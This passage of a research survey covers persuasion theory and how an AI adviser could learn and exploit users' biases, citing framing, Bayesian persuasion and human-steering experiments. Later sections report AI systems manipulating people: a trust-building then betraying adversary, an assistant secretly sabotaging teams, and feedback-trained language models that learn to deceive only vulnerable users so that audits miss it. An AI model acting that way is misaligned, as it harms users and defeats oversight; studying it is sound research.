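With one review, any skepticism stops the adviser, because its story fits the data only as well as the default does. With more data, stopping it takes much more skepticism. The entrepreneur's story fits five times better than the truth, so the investor must discount it by over 80% to reject it. With ten reviews, the adviser can still sell to a maximally open user who discounts its stories by 90%.

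Skepticism also makes the receiver penalize true interpretations that happen to suit the sender. A very skeptical user will accept only interpretations that leave their belief close to the prior, and so may ignore a positive review that the adviser has explained correctly. The extension also doesn't remove the most important kind of naivety, since even the skeptical receiver doesn't consider that the sender chose the interpretation after seeing the data.

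### Laboratory tests

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with 720 people recruited online, half as investors and half as advisers. Both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years and knew that it had changed its chief executive once. The adviser sent the investor a story with three numbers: the year of the change, the success rate before it and the success rate after it. The investor then estimated the current success rate and earned more for accuracy. A third of the advisers earned more if the estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these odds but not which type of adviser they had.

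In one condition the advisers knew the true numbers, and in another they knew only what the investors knew. In both, advisers shifted investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers. The result is more telling in the second condition, because in standard models of communication an adviser with no private information has nothing to convey. The shift there was modest, however. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the registration of a follow-up experiment, puts it at 4.8 percentage points, far below the 23-point jump in the entrepreneur example.

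Advisers also adjusted the rest of the story to support their claim. Those who wanted a high estimate overstated the success rate under the current chief executive and understated it under the previous one, which made the record look like a turnaround.

In a further condition, investors chose between a human adviser's story and one from a computer. When Barron and Fries made the computer's story fit the data better without changing its claim about the current success rate, investors became 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's. This is the best evidence that fit itself persuades, since only the supporting details had changed. In one round the computer's story was exactly true, and investors still chose the human's 49% of the time. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem, because choosing at random would give 50%, a third of the human advisers were trying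 to help, and ten years of results often can't distinguish a true story from a good false one.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth. One told investors exactly what their adviser stood to gain, and another had them form their own view of the data before hearing the adviser's story. In both of these tests, advisers knew the true numbers, so investors had some reason to listen. The planned follow-up, with 720 participants, repeats both tests with advisers who have no extra information, and adds a condition that explicitly warns investors that their adviser has a conflict of interest and no extra information.

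## Wording that changes preferences or choices instead of beliefs

A slogan or a slanted interpretation works by giving the user a false belief. Wording can also change people's choices when their beliefs are correct and don't change, as it seems to do in the disease problem. Economists model this either by letting the choice depend on the presentation or by attaching payoffs to descriptions instead of outcomes.

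### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) take the more general approach in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*. Standard theory describes a person by the option they pick from each set of options A. Salant and Rubinstein add a frame f and write the choice as c(A, f). A frame is anything the person can observe that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot.

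In one of their examples, each option x is worth u(x) to the person, and the default option gets a bonus β. Suppose the adviser shows its user an order form with "buy" already ticked. The user buys when 2p − 1 + β is at least 0, that is, when p is at least (1 − β)/2. With β = 0.2, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the adviser's best signaling scheme sells to 0.3/0.4, or 75% of users. By users' original payoffs, the average loss across all users, including those who don't buy, is 0.15. With β = 0.4, the threshold equals the prior of 0.3, so everyone buys without any evidence from the adviser.

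A user who hears "buy" under the 0.4 threshold correctly believes there is a 40% chance that the product suits them. Reminding everyone that the product suits only 30% of people could correct a prior inflated by a slogan, but it would not counteract the effect of the ticked box.

Other frames work through order and attention. A person who takes the first acceptable option on a list will buy whichever acceptable product the adviser lists first. If a person considers only the first n options, they will never choose one listed later. In an advertising example, the person multiplies each option's weight by its number of advertisements and picks the option with the highest result, so the seller can make any option win by advertising it enough.

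Salant and Rubinstein also ask what an observer could learn from a person's choices without seeing the frames. Suppose each frame gives the person a definite ranking of the options. Suppose also that if they pick x from set A under some frame and from set B under some frame, then they pick x from the combined set under some frame. Their choices then look exactly like those of someone with stable but incomplete preferences, who ranks x above y only if the person chooses x over y in every frame. A seller whose records leave out the wording therefore can't tell a customer whose preferences change with the wording from one who is undecided.

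### Payoffs that depend on descriptions

*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) makes payoffs depend directly on language. Each game comes with a set of statements that the players can use to describe what happens. A *situation* is a collection of these statements that can all be true together but would contradict any other statement in the set. Payoffs depend on the situation, so a player can prefer one outcome to another only if the language can express the difference.

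If the statements are only about who made which move, the model is ordinary game theory. With a coarser language, it reproduces familiar quirks of shoppers. Suppose a buyer thinks of prices near $300 in steps of $10 and prices near $20,000 in steps of $500. They then care about the difference between $299 and $300 but not the one between $300 and $301. They will also drive across town to save $50 on a $300 purchase but not on a $20,050 car, because $20,000 and $20,050 have the same description.

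A richer language can include statements about beliefs. In a game called "indignant altruism", Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. But neither likes living up to low expectations, so if Bob is certain that Alice will defect, defecting gives her −1 whatever he does. The same holds for Bob if Alice is certain that he will defect.

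This game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which each player's strategy is best for them and each correctly predicts the other's strategy. If Alice cooperates with any positive probability, Bob, who predicts her correctly, is not certain that she will defect. The ordinary payoffs then apply, and she would do better never to cooperate. But if she never cooperates, Bob is certain that she will defect, so defecting gives her −1 when cooperating would give her at least 0. Randomizing doesn't help, because her payoff from defecting jumps as soon as Bob is less than certain that she will defect.

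Bjorndahl and colleagues turn to a weaker concept, *rationalizability*, which drops the requirement that predictions be correct. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Alice can reasonably cooperate if she thinks Bob is sure she will defect, and reasonably defect if she thinks he expects cooperation. Both moves are therefore rationalizable, so the theory no longer predicts what she will do. They show that a rationalizable strategy always exists if the payoffs depend on only finitely many statements.

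This problem arises because each player cares about what the other expects, so an adviser that only relabels a price doesn't face it. No player in the paper's games chooses the language, but a persuader may be able to. For example, a salesperson who discusses a car's price in thousands of dollars may be teaching the buyer to ignore the hundreds.

### How a reference point reverses a choice

Tversky and Kahneman use their *prospect theory* to explain the disease problem as a case where the wording moves the reference point. A simple version of the theory reproduces the reversal. In it, a gain of x lives is worth √x and a loss of x lives is worth −k√x, where k is a positive number.

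When the options describe lives saved, saving 200 for certain is worth √200 = 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3 = 8.2, so people choose the certain option. When the options describe deaths, losses are multiplied by a positive constant k. A certain loss of 400 is then worth −k√400 = −20k, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −2k√600/3 = −16.3k, so people choose the gamble. Any power between 0 and 1 in place of the square root gives the same reversal.

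The value of k makes no difference here, because each question compares gains with gains or losses with losses. It matters when a choice mixes gains with losses. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain, corresponds to a k above 1, and it explains why customers mind paying a card surcharge more than missing a cash discount.

The calculation overstates the shift, though. If everyone had this value function, support for the certain option would fall from 100% to zero, but in the experiment it fell from 72% to 22%. A realistic model would let people differ from one another or choose with some randomness.

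Reference points are also hard to use in practice. Loss aversion suggests that employees should work harder if they receive a bonus in advance and must return it when they miss a target. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) tested this by randomly choosing which of 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses in advance. The estimates were somewhat imprecise but strongly indicated that paying in advance had large negative effects. For example, the threat of losing the money can give people more reason to game the targets.

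### Evidence from loaded words

Some of the clearest evidence that wording alone changes choices comes from the dictator game. The recipient makes no move in this game, so the wording can't work by changing what the dictator expects the recipient to do. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) gave 567 people a version in which the dictator either kept $0.50 or gave it all to the recipient. They described these options in six ways, using the verbs "steal", "take", "demand", "give", "donate" and "boost". Dictators were most generous when choosing whether to "steal" the money and least generous when choosing whether to "boost" the other participant. In a second study with 221 people, moral judgments of the actions accounted for the differences.

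*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews similar results from other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. People refuse more often when refusing is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". When people choose between an equal split and an unequal one with a larger total, they tend to choose the equal split if the options are labelled "more fair" and "less fair", and the larger total if they are labelled "more generous" and "less generous". Results are mixed for dictator games in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator can take it.

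These experiments keep the payoffs fixed, but they don't rule out every effect on beliefs. A player in the dictator role may infer from the word "steal" what other people consider acceptable. Some of the studies in the review find that wording affects choices by changing what people see as socially appropriate.

### Do people choose loaded words strategically?

If words change what dictators do, recipients have a reason to choose words that benefit them. *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021) reports three experiments on whether they do. In the first, 332 recipients chose which of the six descriptions a dictator would see. They were paid according to the decision of a dictator in the earlier study who had read that description. Recipients chose "steal" more often than chance (one in six), and "boost" and "demand" less often.

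They might simply have liked the word "steal", so the second experiment asked 162 recipients to choose between "steal" and "boost" and then say what they expected. Half of those who chose "steal" expected to get the money, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost".

In the third experiment, 177 people chose between the same two descriptions, some as recipients and some as dictators. Of the recipients, 50% chose "steal", compared with 30.5% of the dictators. The researchers estimate from this gap that about 20% of people choose the words strategically. Part of the gap may come from dictators who chose "boost" because it made keeping the money easier to justify. Recipients in the last two experiments, who had only two descriptions to choose from, showed no clear preference for "steal", so the evidence of strategy comes mainly from their expectations and the comparison with dictators.

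Recipients also misjudged "demand". They avoided it, although dictators in the earlier study had been about as generous when the word was "demand" as when it was "give", "take" or "donate". An AI that measured responses to each word would not make this mistake. The dictators never learned that recipients had chosen the words. If they had known, "steal" might have seemed manipulative and made them less generous.

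A modeler who wants to include wording in a payoff function needs a number for each description. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) propose using a language model to supply it. They collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles. For each set, they asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 7 how positively people would view keeping all the money, giving half and giving everything. They report that the gap between the scores for the generous options and the score for keeping everything helps explain how many people shared.

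In the adviser example, such a score would work like the default's bonus. A warmer word for buying would add to the payoff from buying and lower the belief at which the user buys. The method needs testing on new wordings because GPT-4's training data may include the published results of some of these experiments.

### Choosing a frame together with a menu

A seller usually controls the products and prices as well as the words. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) study a seller who chooses a menu and a frame together. The frame makes higher quality seem more valuable at the point of sale, as classical music in a shop seems to do. The effect then wears off, and buyers who find they paid more than the product is worth to them return it for a full refund. Online shoppers in the European Union, for example, have 14 days to do this.

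Free returns make framing useless if the seller offers one product to identical buyers, because nobody keeps a product they overpaid for. In the adviser example, a user who bought because of the ticked box would reconsider at home, once again see an even chance as the minimum, and return the product. The adviser would again sell to 60% of users.

A frame can change which product a buyer picks from a menu. Suppose buyers value a premium product at 10 and a basic one at 4, both cost nothing to make, and a regulator requires the seller to offer the basic one for 1. Buyers gain 3 by choosing the basic product, so without a frame the seller can charge at most 7 for the premium one. If a frame makes the upgrade seem worth 8 instead of 6, the seller can charge 9, and buyers keep the product because it is still worth 10 to them. If the upgrade seems worth 9 or more, the seller can charge the full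 10, and the regulation no longer helps buyers. Salant and Siegel show that when the seller can also adjust quality and the frame is too weak for the seller to capture the buyers' whole gain, the seller raises quality past the point where further improvement is worth its cost.

Framing also helps a seller charge different buyers different prices. In one example, quality costs nothing to produce, and each buyer values the product in proportion to its quality. Suppose full quality is worth 6 to keen buyers and 4 to ordinary ones, and the frame temporarily adds 2 to both values.

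If 60% of buyers are keen, the seller's best plan without a frame is to sell full quality to everyone for 4. With the frame, it offers half quality for 2 and full quality for 6. In the shop, full quality seems worth 8 to a keen buyer and half quality 4, so both offers seem to give a gain of 2. The keen buyer chooses full quality and has no reason to return it later, since it really is worth 6 to them. The table gives averages per buyer.

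| Share of keen buyers | Frame | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 4.4 | 0 |
| 80% | No | 4.8 | 0 |
| 80% | Yes | 5.2 | 0 |

When 60% of buyers are keen, the frame reduces the total gain from 5.2 to 4.4, because ordinary buyers get a worse product. When 80% are keen, a seller without a frame would serve only them. The frame makes it profitable to serve ordinary buyers too, so the total gain rises, but the seller keeps all of the increase.

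A frame that is too strong can lower the seller's profit. If the frame makes the premium product irresistible to ordinary buyers, they will buy it and then return it. To prevent this, the seller may have to cut the price of the basic product so far that the seller would earn more without the frame.

Salant and Siegel also study an insurer that highlights one policy, which becomes a reference point like the ones in the disease problem. Buyers expect that if they have an accident, they will regret having bought less cover than the highlighted policy offers. If the insurer serves high-risk customers, it does best by highlighting the policy meant for them, and that policy then pays out more than an accident costs them.

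All of these results depend on the frame wearing off before the refund period ends. Shop music stops when the customer leaves, but an AI adviser could renew the frame if it is still talking to the user when they consider a return.

### Ambiguity as a change in payoffs

A sender can also influence a receiver by leaving the meaning of its messages unclear. In *ambiguous persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2019), the sender commits to a set of signaling schemes, and nobody knows how likely each one is to be in use. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to each scheme, which produces a set of posteriors, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over that set.

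Suppose a user choosing a phone plan has a 30% chance of being a heavy user. A heavy-use plan and a light-use plan each give a gain of 1 if they match the user and a loss of 1 if they don't. The adviser wants to sell a flexible plan, which always gives 0.2. Without advice, the user picks the light-use plan, which has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A Bayesian user takes the flexible plan only if the chance of heavy use is between 40% and 60%, so the best ordinary signaling scheme sells it to 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of users.

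Now suppose the adviser shows each user a red or a blue label. Red means heavy use under one scheme and light use under the other, and the user can't tell which scheme applies. Whichever label they see, heavy use might be certain or impossible. Either specialized plan could therefore lose 1, so every user, preparing for the worst, takes the flexible plan. They gain 0.2 and would have gained 0.4 by ignoring the label. The label changes the choice only of users who prepare for the worst. A user who considered the two schemes equally likely would learn nothing from it and still choose the light plan.

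Cheng (2021), in *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion*, shows that concavification solves these problems too. For each ordinary posterior p, the modeler considers every set of posteriors that contains p, finds the receiver's response to each set, and records the sender's highest payoff, calculated at p. Concavifying this new graph gives the sender's best payoff. In the phone example, the ordinary graph is 1 only between 0.4 and 0.6, but the new graph is 1 everywhere, because the set of all posteriors contains every p and leads the user to the flexible plan.

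Ambiguous persuasion is therefore equivalent to Bayesian persuasion with distorted payoffs. The best result an adviser can get by confusing a cautious user about what its messages mean is the same as the best it could get with a Bayesian user who had different preferences.

### Which choice shows what the person wants?

So far, this section has measured users' gains by their payoffs without the frame. Salant and Siegel justify this by arguing that frames are temporary and irrelevant to what a product is really worth to the buyer. The argument is reasonable for shop music, since a shop can turn the music off. It is harder to apply to the disease problem, which can't be described without a frame.

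*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard for judging which options are better for a person without knowing their true preferences. Under this standard, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the choice between two options changes with the frame, the standard doesn't rank them. The paper proves that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

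The standard gives the least guidance where framing affects choices most. It doesn't rank the two programs in the disease problem. It also doesn't rank buying and not buying for a user who buys at the prior only because the box is ticked, so it can't count that sale as a harm, even though such users lose 0.4 on average by their original payoffs. A more skillful persuader makes the problem worse. If an adviser can find, for each option, some wording that leads the user to choose it, the standard no longer ranks any of them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that inconsistencies across every conceivable situation could make choice almost useless as a guide.

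Their remedy is to leave out some choices, such as those made when the presentation confused or manipulated the person. This requires a reason to discard one choice and keep the other without assuming which option is better for the person. Evidence that the user misunderstood the form could be such a reason. There is no such reason in the disease problem, because both descriptions were accurate.

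Someone also has to decide which features are frames and which are part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when somebody else made the decision, as a car's color would. Other features, such as the time at which a person chooses, are conditions of the choice and so count as frames. By this test, the word "steal" is probably a frame, because a dictator who receives money through someone else's decision hasn't stolen it. But a person who sincerely wants not to be a thief might object that the word describes what they care about.

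Even choices that agree in every frame may be a poor guide to a person's interests. Salant and Rubinstein argue that choice and well-being are separate concepts, and that equating them is a strong assumption. In their example, a person considers only the first few options that catch their attention. This person's choices rank x above y only if the person both prefers x to y and notices x first. An observer can't tell from this ranking which of the two orders is the preference and which is attention, but an adviser would want to follow only the preference order.

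## How an AI can learn a person's bias from their responses

So far the sender has known how the receiver errs. The adviser in the running example knew that a stubborn user gives the correct posterior a weight λ of 0.8, and set its recommendations accordingly. A real adviser would have to infer λ, usually from the user's actions, because people seldom report their beliefs as probabilities.

### Testing for a bias

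In *Bias Detection via Signaling*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) study a tester who only wants to know whether a person's bias is above or below some level, and who has no stake in what the person chooses. The bias is linear underreaction, measured as 1 − λ. The tester sends a message that would leave someone with exactly that level of bias undecided, so the person's choice shows whether their bias is above or below it.

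To test whether a user's λ is above 0.8, the adviser can use the scheme most likely to persuade a user with λ = 0.8 to buy. After "buy", the correct posterior is 0.55, which leaves such a user at exactly even odds. A user who then buys has a λ of at least 0.8, and one who declines has a λ of at most 0.8. The response to "don't buy" reveals nothing, because everyone declines after hearing it. If the adviser repeats the scheme with a new product each round, "buy" comes up 54.5% of the time, so the test takes 1.8 rounds on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no test is faster, even one that changes its scheme along the way. To measure λ, the adviser can repeatedly run the test at the midpoint of the remaining range. Seven responses to "buy" locate λ to within 0.01.

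Some biases can't be told apart. No evidence persuades a user whose λ is below 2/7, so users with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 behave identically. In other problems, a single message is always enough to show whether a user's λ is above or below a threshold. Suppose the phone customer from the last section has a 50% chance of being a heavy user. They take the flexible plan by default, switch to the heavy-use plan above 60%, and switch to the light-use plan below 40%. A tester can send one of two messages with equal probability, one with a correct posterior of 62.5% and the other with 37.5%. Either message would leave a customer with λ = 0.8 undecided between the default and a specialized plan, so the customer's choice shows whether their λ is above or below 0.8.

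### Learning while selling

An adviser that earns money from sales can't test a person's bias without losing some of that money. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who plays T rounds with the same receiver, with a new state drawn each round, and sees only the receiver's actions. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the total amount by which the sender is expected to fall short of one who knew λ from the start.

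In the worked example, the prior is 0.25, the receiver acts when their belief is at least 0.6, and λ, the weight they put on the correct posterior, is 0.7. To bring the receiver's belief to 0.6, the correct posterior q must satisfy 0.7q + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, so q is 0.75. Posteriors average to the prior, so a sender who knows λ succeeds in 0.25/0.75, or one third, of rounds. With a Bayesian receiver, the same sender would succeed in 0.25/0.6, or 42%.

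A sender who doesn't know λ can start by revealing the state. This persuades anyone who can be persuaded, meaning anyone with a λ of at least 0.47, but it succeeds in only 25% of rounds. To succeed more often, the sender has to try weaker evidence, which means guessing that λ is higher.

Suppose the sender acts as if λ were 0.6. Its recommendation has a correct posterior of 0.83, the receiver follows it, and the success rate is 30%, a loss of 3.3 percentage points. If the sender instead acts as if λ were 0.8, the posterior is 0.69, which is too low for the receiver ever to act, and the sender loses all 33.3 points. Both guesses are off by 0.1, but the overestimate loses ten times as much. A shop that doesn't know what a customer will pay faces the same problem, since a price slightly too low loses a little revenue and a price slightly too high loses the sale. Pan and colleagues adapt a method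 that Kleinberg and Leighton developed for pricing.

Binary search always tests the midpoint, regardless of this difference. For the remaining error to be harmless over T rounds, the sender must narrow the range for λ to about 1/T, which takes log₂ T halvings. Many of the midpoints may be too high, and each of those loses up to one sale, so regret grows in proportion to log T.

Pan and colleagues' *safe exploration* method approaches λ from below. The sender starts at the lowest possible value and raises it in equal steps until the receiver refuses. It then returns to the last value that worked and squares the step size.

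| Step size | Values of λ that work | Value refused | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| 1/4 | none | 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| 1/16 | 0.53, 0.59, 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| 1/256 | eleven, from 0.658 to 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.697 to 0.701 |

Each climb adds at most a constant amount of regret. If the range has length L and the step is L², the sender takes at most about 1/L steps. Each successful step adds regret at most proportional to L, because the tested value is within L of the truth. The successful steps therefore add at most a constant in total, and the refusal that ends the climb adds at most one lost sale. Squaring the step shrinks the range so quickly that the number of climbs over T rounds grows only like log log T. Over a million rounds, six climbs are enough, whereas binary search needs 20 halvings. Pan and colleagues prove that no method has regret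 of a lower order than log log T.

The advantage takes a long time to appear. The sender loses about four sales during the search in the table. Binary search would get about as close with seven tests, but the receiver would refuse four of them, and the sender would again lose about four sales.

In the adviser example, the best test of a given λ is also the best way to sell to a user with that λ. This is not always true with more actions or states, because an informative message may sell badly. Pan and colleagues' general method therefore starts with Chen and colleagues' test, ignoring sales until it has a rough estimate of λ, and then makes small, cautious changes to a scheme that sells well. Regret is still of order log log T. Under some regularity conditions, this also holds if the products and payoffs change from round to round, as long as the sender knows them and λ stays the same.

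### Whether the user gains from being understood

Pan and colleagues prove that a receiver with linear underreaction never does worse on average than with no persuasion, whatever scheme the sender uses. Suppose a message leads a user to switch from their default choice. Switching looked unattractive at the prior but attractive at the user's new belief. The correct posterior lies further from the prior in the same direction, and the value of switching changes linearly with belief, so switching is at least as attractive there. This argument applies only to users who update too little. The user with base-rate neglect, who updates too far toward buying, lost 0.16 on average.

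Whether users benefit when the sender knows their λ depends on what the sender would do without knowing it. If the adviser in the running example mistook a user with λ = 0.8 for a Bayesian, its evidence would be too weak and the user would never buy. An adviser that knew λ would give stronger evidence, and the user would gain 0.055.

A sender who knows λ can leave the receiver better or worse off than one who wrongly takes them for a Bayesian. Pan and colleagues give an example with three actions, which can be thought of as buying nothing, a cheap product or an expensive one. The mistaken sender aims to sell the expensive product. If λ is 1/3, it sells only the cheap one, but its evidence is stronger than that sale required, and the receiver gains 0.3. A sender who knew λ would offer just enough evidence to sell the cheap product, and the receiver would gain 0.25. If λ is 0.2, the mistaken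 sender sells nothing and the receiver gains nothing, whereas with an informed sender they would gain 1/3.

The user does better with a cautious sender than with one that has learned their bias. In the instance with a threshold of 0.6, suppose the user gains 2 from a suitable product and loses 3 from an unsuitable one. The user gains 0.5 per round while the sender starts by revealing the state, but only 0.25 once it has learned that λ is 0.7.

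The user therefore has a reason to seem more stubborn than they are. The receiver in Pan and colleagues' model doesn't do this, because they choose the best action in each round without thinking ahead. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a receiver who does think ahead, although the sender is learning the receiver's prior and not a bias. In one example, a platform sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed, so it earns money whenever the customer continues. The platform knows how likely the model is to handle a request. A customer might stop early on purpose to get franker assessments from the platform later.

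Li and Lin's method has the sender record an action but wait a fixed number of rounds before using it. A receiver who cares less about the distant future then gains little by misleading the sender. The receiver will still mislead when nearly indifferent between two actions, but this distorts the estimate only slightly. Regret grows no faster than the square of log T. The method requires the receiver to be less patient than the sender, which is plausible when a company deals with individual customers.

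### What a conversation lacks

These theorems assume that the bias stays fixed, but a person might be stubborn about medicine and easily led about phones, or grow warier after a bad purchase. The sender also has to know the receiver's payoffs. Chen and colleagues conjecture that if each person's payoffs and prior are both unknown, no test can detect the bias. An adviser selling one product needs less information, because it only has to find how strong the evidence must be for the user to buy. Pan and colleagues show that in this two-action case, regret remains of order log log T even if the prior is unknown too. With more actions or states, regret is at least of order log T, and the best achievable rate is an open question.

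The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the user and the adviser interact over many comparable rounds. In each round, the user must know the signaling scheme, face a new state drawn from the same known prior, and make a choice that the adviser can see. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a mattress makes one decision, perhaps days later in a shop, where the chatbot can't see it.

In the theory, a single refusal proves that λ is no higher than the tested value, but real choices are also noisy. In Tang and Ho's urn experiment, the share of people choosing an option rose gradually with the evidence. Suppose a user whose λ is just above the tested value buys 55% of the time after a "buy" recommendation, and a user whose λ is just below it buys 45% of the time. The adviser would need about 270 recommendations to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error. Pan and colleagues list noisy feedback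 among the problems they leave open.

### Steering people without a theory of their bias

An AI can also learn directly which inputs lead to which choices, without using an updating rule. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a task, using records of people who had played it normally. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by reward, to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person toward a chosen goal. Finally, they used the adversary on real people. They trained it on a simulation first because it needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than volunteers could supply.

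In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and sometimes earned a cent. The adversary decided in advance which square would pay on each trial, and had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. After it trained on data from 484 people, 157 new people did the task and chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary assigned the target's rewards to trials when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to trials when they were unlikely to choose that one.

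The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had no information about how each person was responding, so it must have exploited a weakness that many of them shared.

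In the third task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, played against 209 people. It returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. The same method can also serve a cooperative goal. Another version, trained to equalize earnings, played against 155 people and produced a smaller earnings gap than random repayment did.

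Knowing how people choose made a large difference. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the first task against a standard formula for learning from rewards. This adversary got the formula to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network trained on human data to choose it only 58% of the time. An adviser that assumes the wrong updating rule could likewise lose much of its influence.

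A handwritten rule can also produce this effect, without learning from data. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to design reward schedules for the two-option task, and the organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered a handwritten rule based on the idea that people like regularity. It paid out on the target side in an easily recognized pattern and broke the pattern off whenever the person tried the other side. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved, and the rule beat every other entry. It also cost people money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6.

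By contrast, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that schedules designed with quantitative models of choice work best in the same kind of task. Either way, a persuader with a good guess about psychology can be quite effective in a simple task.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) compares the two approaches in teams that worked with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved honestly for ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for fifteen. It planned its attack with a model based on theories of cognition for 12 teams and a model learned from data for 13. The data-driven attack lowered scores significantly more than the theory-based one. The theory-based attack had no statistically significant effect, but with so few teams, this is only weak evidence that it failed. The study measured each attack's own effect against a score projected from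 the first ten rounds, which may differ from what the teams would have scored without an attack.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues examine what such adversaries change in a person. They fitted networks to people's choices, using four internal units so that a researcher could examine each part. In the two-option task, the adversary changed how people responded to getting no reward but did not significantly change how they responded to a reward. A person's ordinary behavior also predicted how susceptible they were to these changes, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose using this relationship to detect manipulation early, but an adviser could also use it to choose its targets.

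In the three tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues used, the AI controlled only rewards, repayments or the order of symbols, and did not use persuasive language. Their results show that a program can learn to exploit patterns in people's choices that nobody has described to it, but they do not measure how much it could influence people with words.

### When approval is the reward

The researchers in these experiments deliberately trained programs to steer people, but developers can get a similar result by accident if they train a language model on users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and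 deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Training that rewards approval can teach a model to lie to vulnerable users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose 70% of users in each group approve of an honest answer, while a flattering lie wins approval from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the others. Telling the lie to everyone would cut average approval to 21.5%, but telling it only to vulnerable users would raise approval from 70% to 70.5%, and the training favors any such gain. The model needs only some clue in the conversation that separates the two groups.

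Selective lying is also harder to detect. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Average satisfaction goes up, so the system appears to have improved by the developer's own figures.

Williams and Carroll simulated their users, so their experiment shows what this kind of training rewards, but not how many real people are vulnerable or how clearly their messages reveal it. If messages do contain clues to a person's vulnerability, the model doesn't need the long series of rounds with one person that the theorems require. It can learn from many people's conversations which clues predict approval, then respond to those clues in a new person's first message.

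## What experiments with language models and people show

The programs that Dezfouli and colleagues trained steered people through rewards and repayments. A language model uses words, and one sentence can give evidence, set a frame, suggest an interpretation and exploit a bias at once. To find out which of these changed someone's mind, researchers have to vary one and hold the rest fixed. They can measure the effect of information by changing the evidence and keeping the style, and the effect of other influences by doing the reverse. Most experiments on AI persuasion change the evidence and the style together.

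### Persuasion games in ordinary language

Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, brought ordinary language into persuasion games. They paired people online for ten trials. In each trial one player, the expert, saw seven scored reviews of a hotel and sent one of them, without its score, to the other player, who then chose between the hotel and staying at home. Staying at home paid a fixed amount, and the hotel paid a random draw from the seven scores. The expert's earnings rose with the number of times the other player chose the hotel. Experts could not commit in advance to a rule for choosing reviews, but a misleading review could damage their reputation for the remaining trials.

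Apel and colleagues also ran versions in which the expert sent a score instead of a text. Players' behavior was closer to the equilibrium of a simplified version of the game when the expert sent texts. The comparison can't show why, because a review contains both facts and a tone that its score lacks.

More recent studies use language models as both sender and receiver. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a benchmark of 475 cases from online debates and earlier persuasion research. The receiver rates its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), reads the sender's argument for the claim, and rates it again. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, the best sender, DeepSeek-R1, raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. The weakest sender over three rounds raised it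 by 0.23 points.

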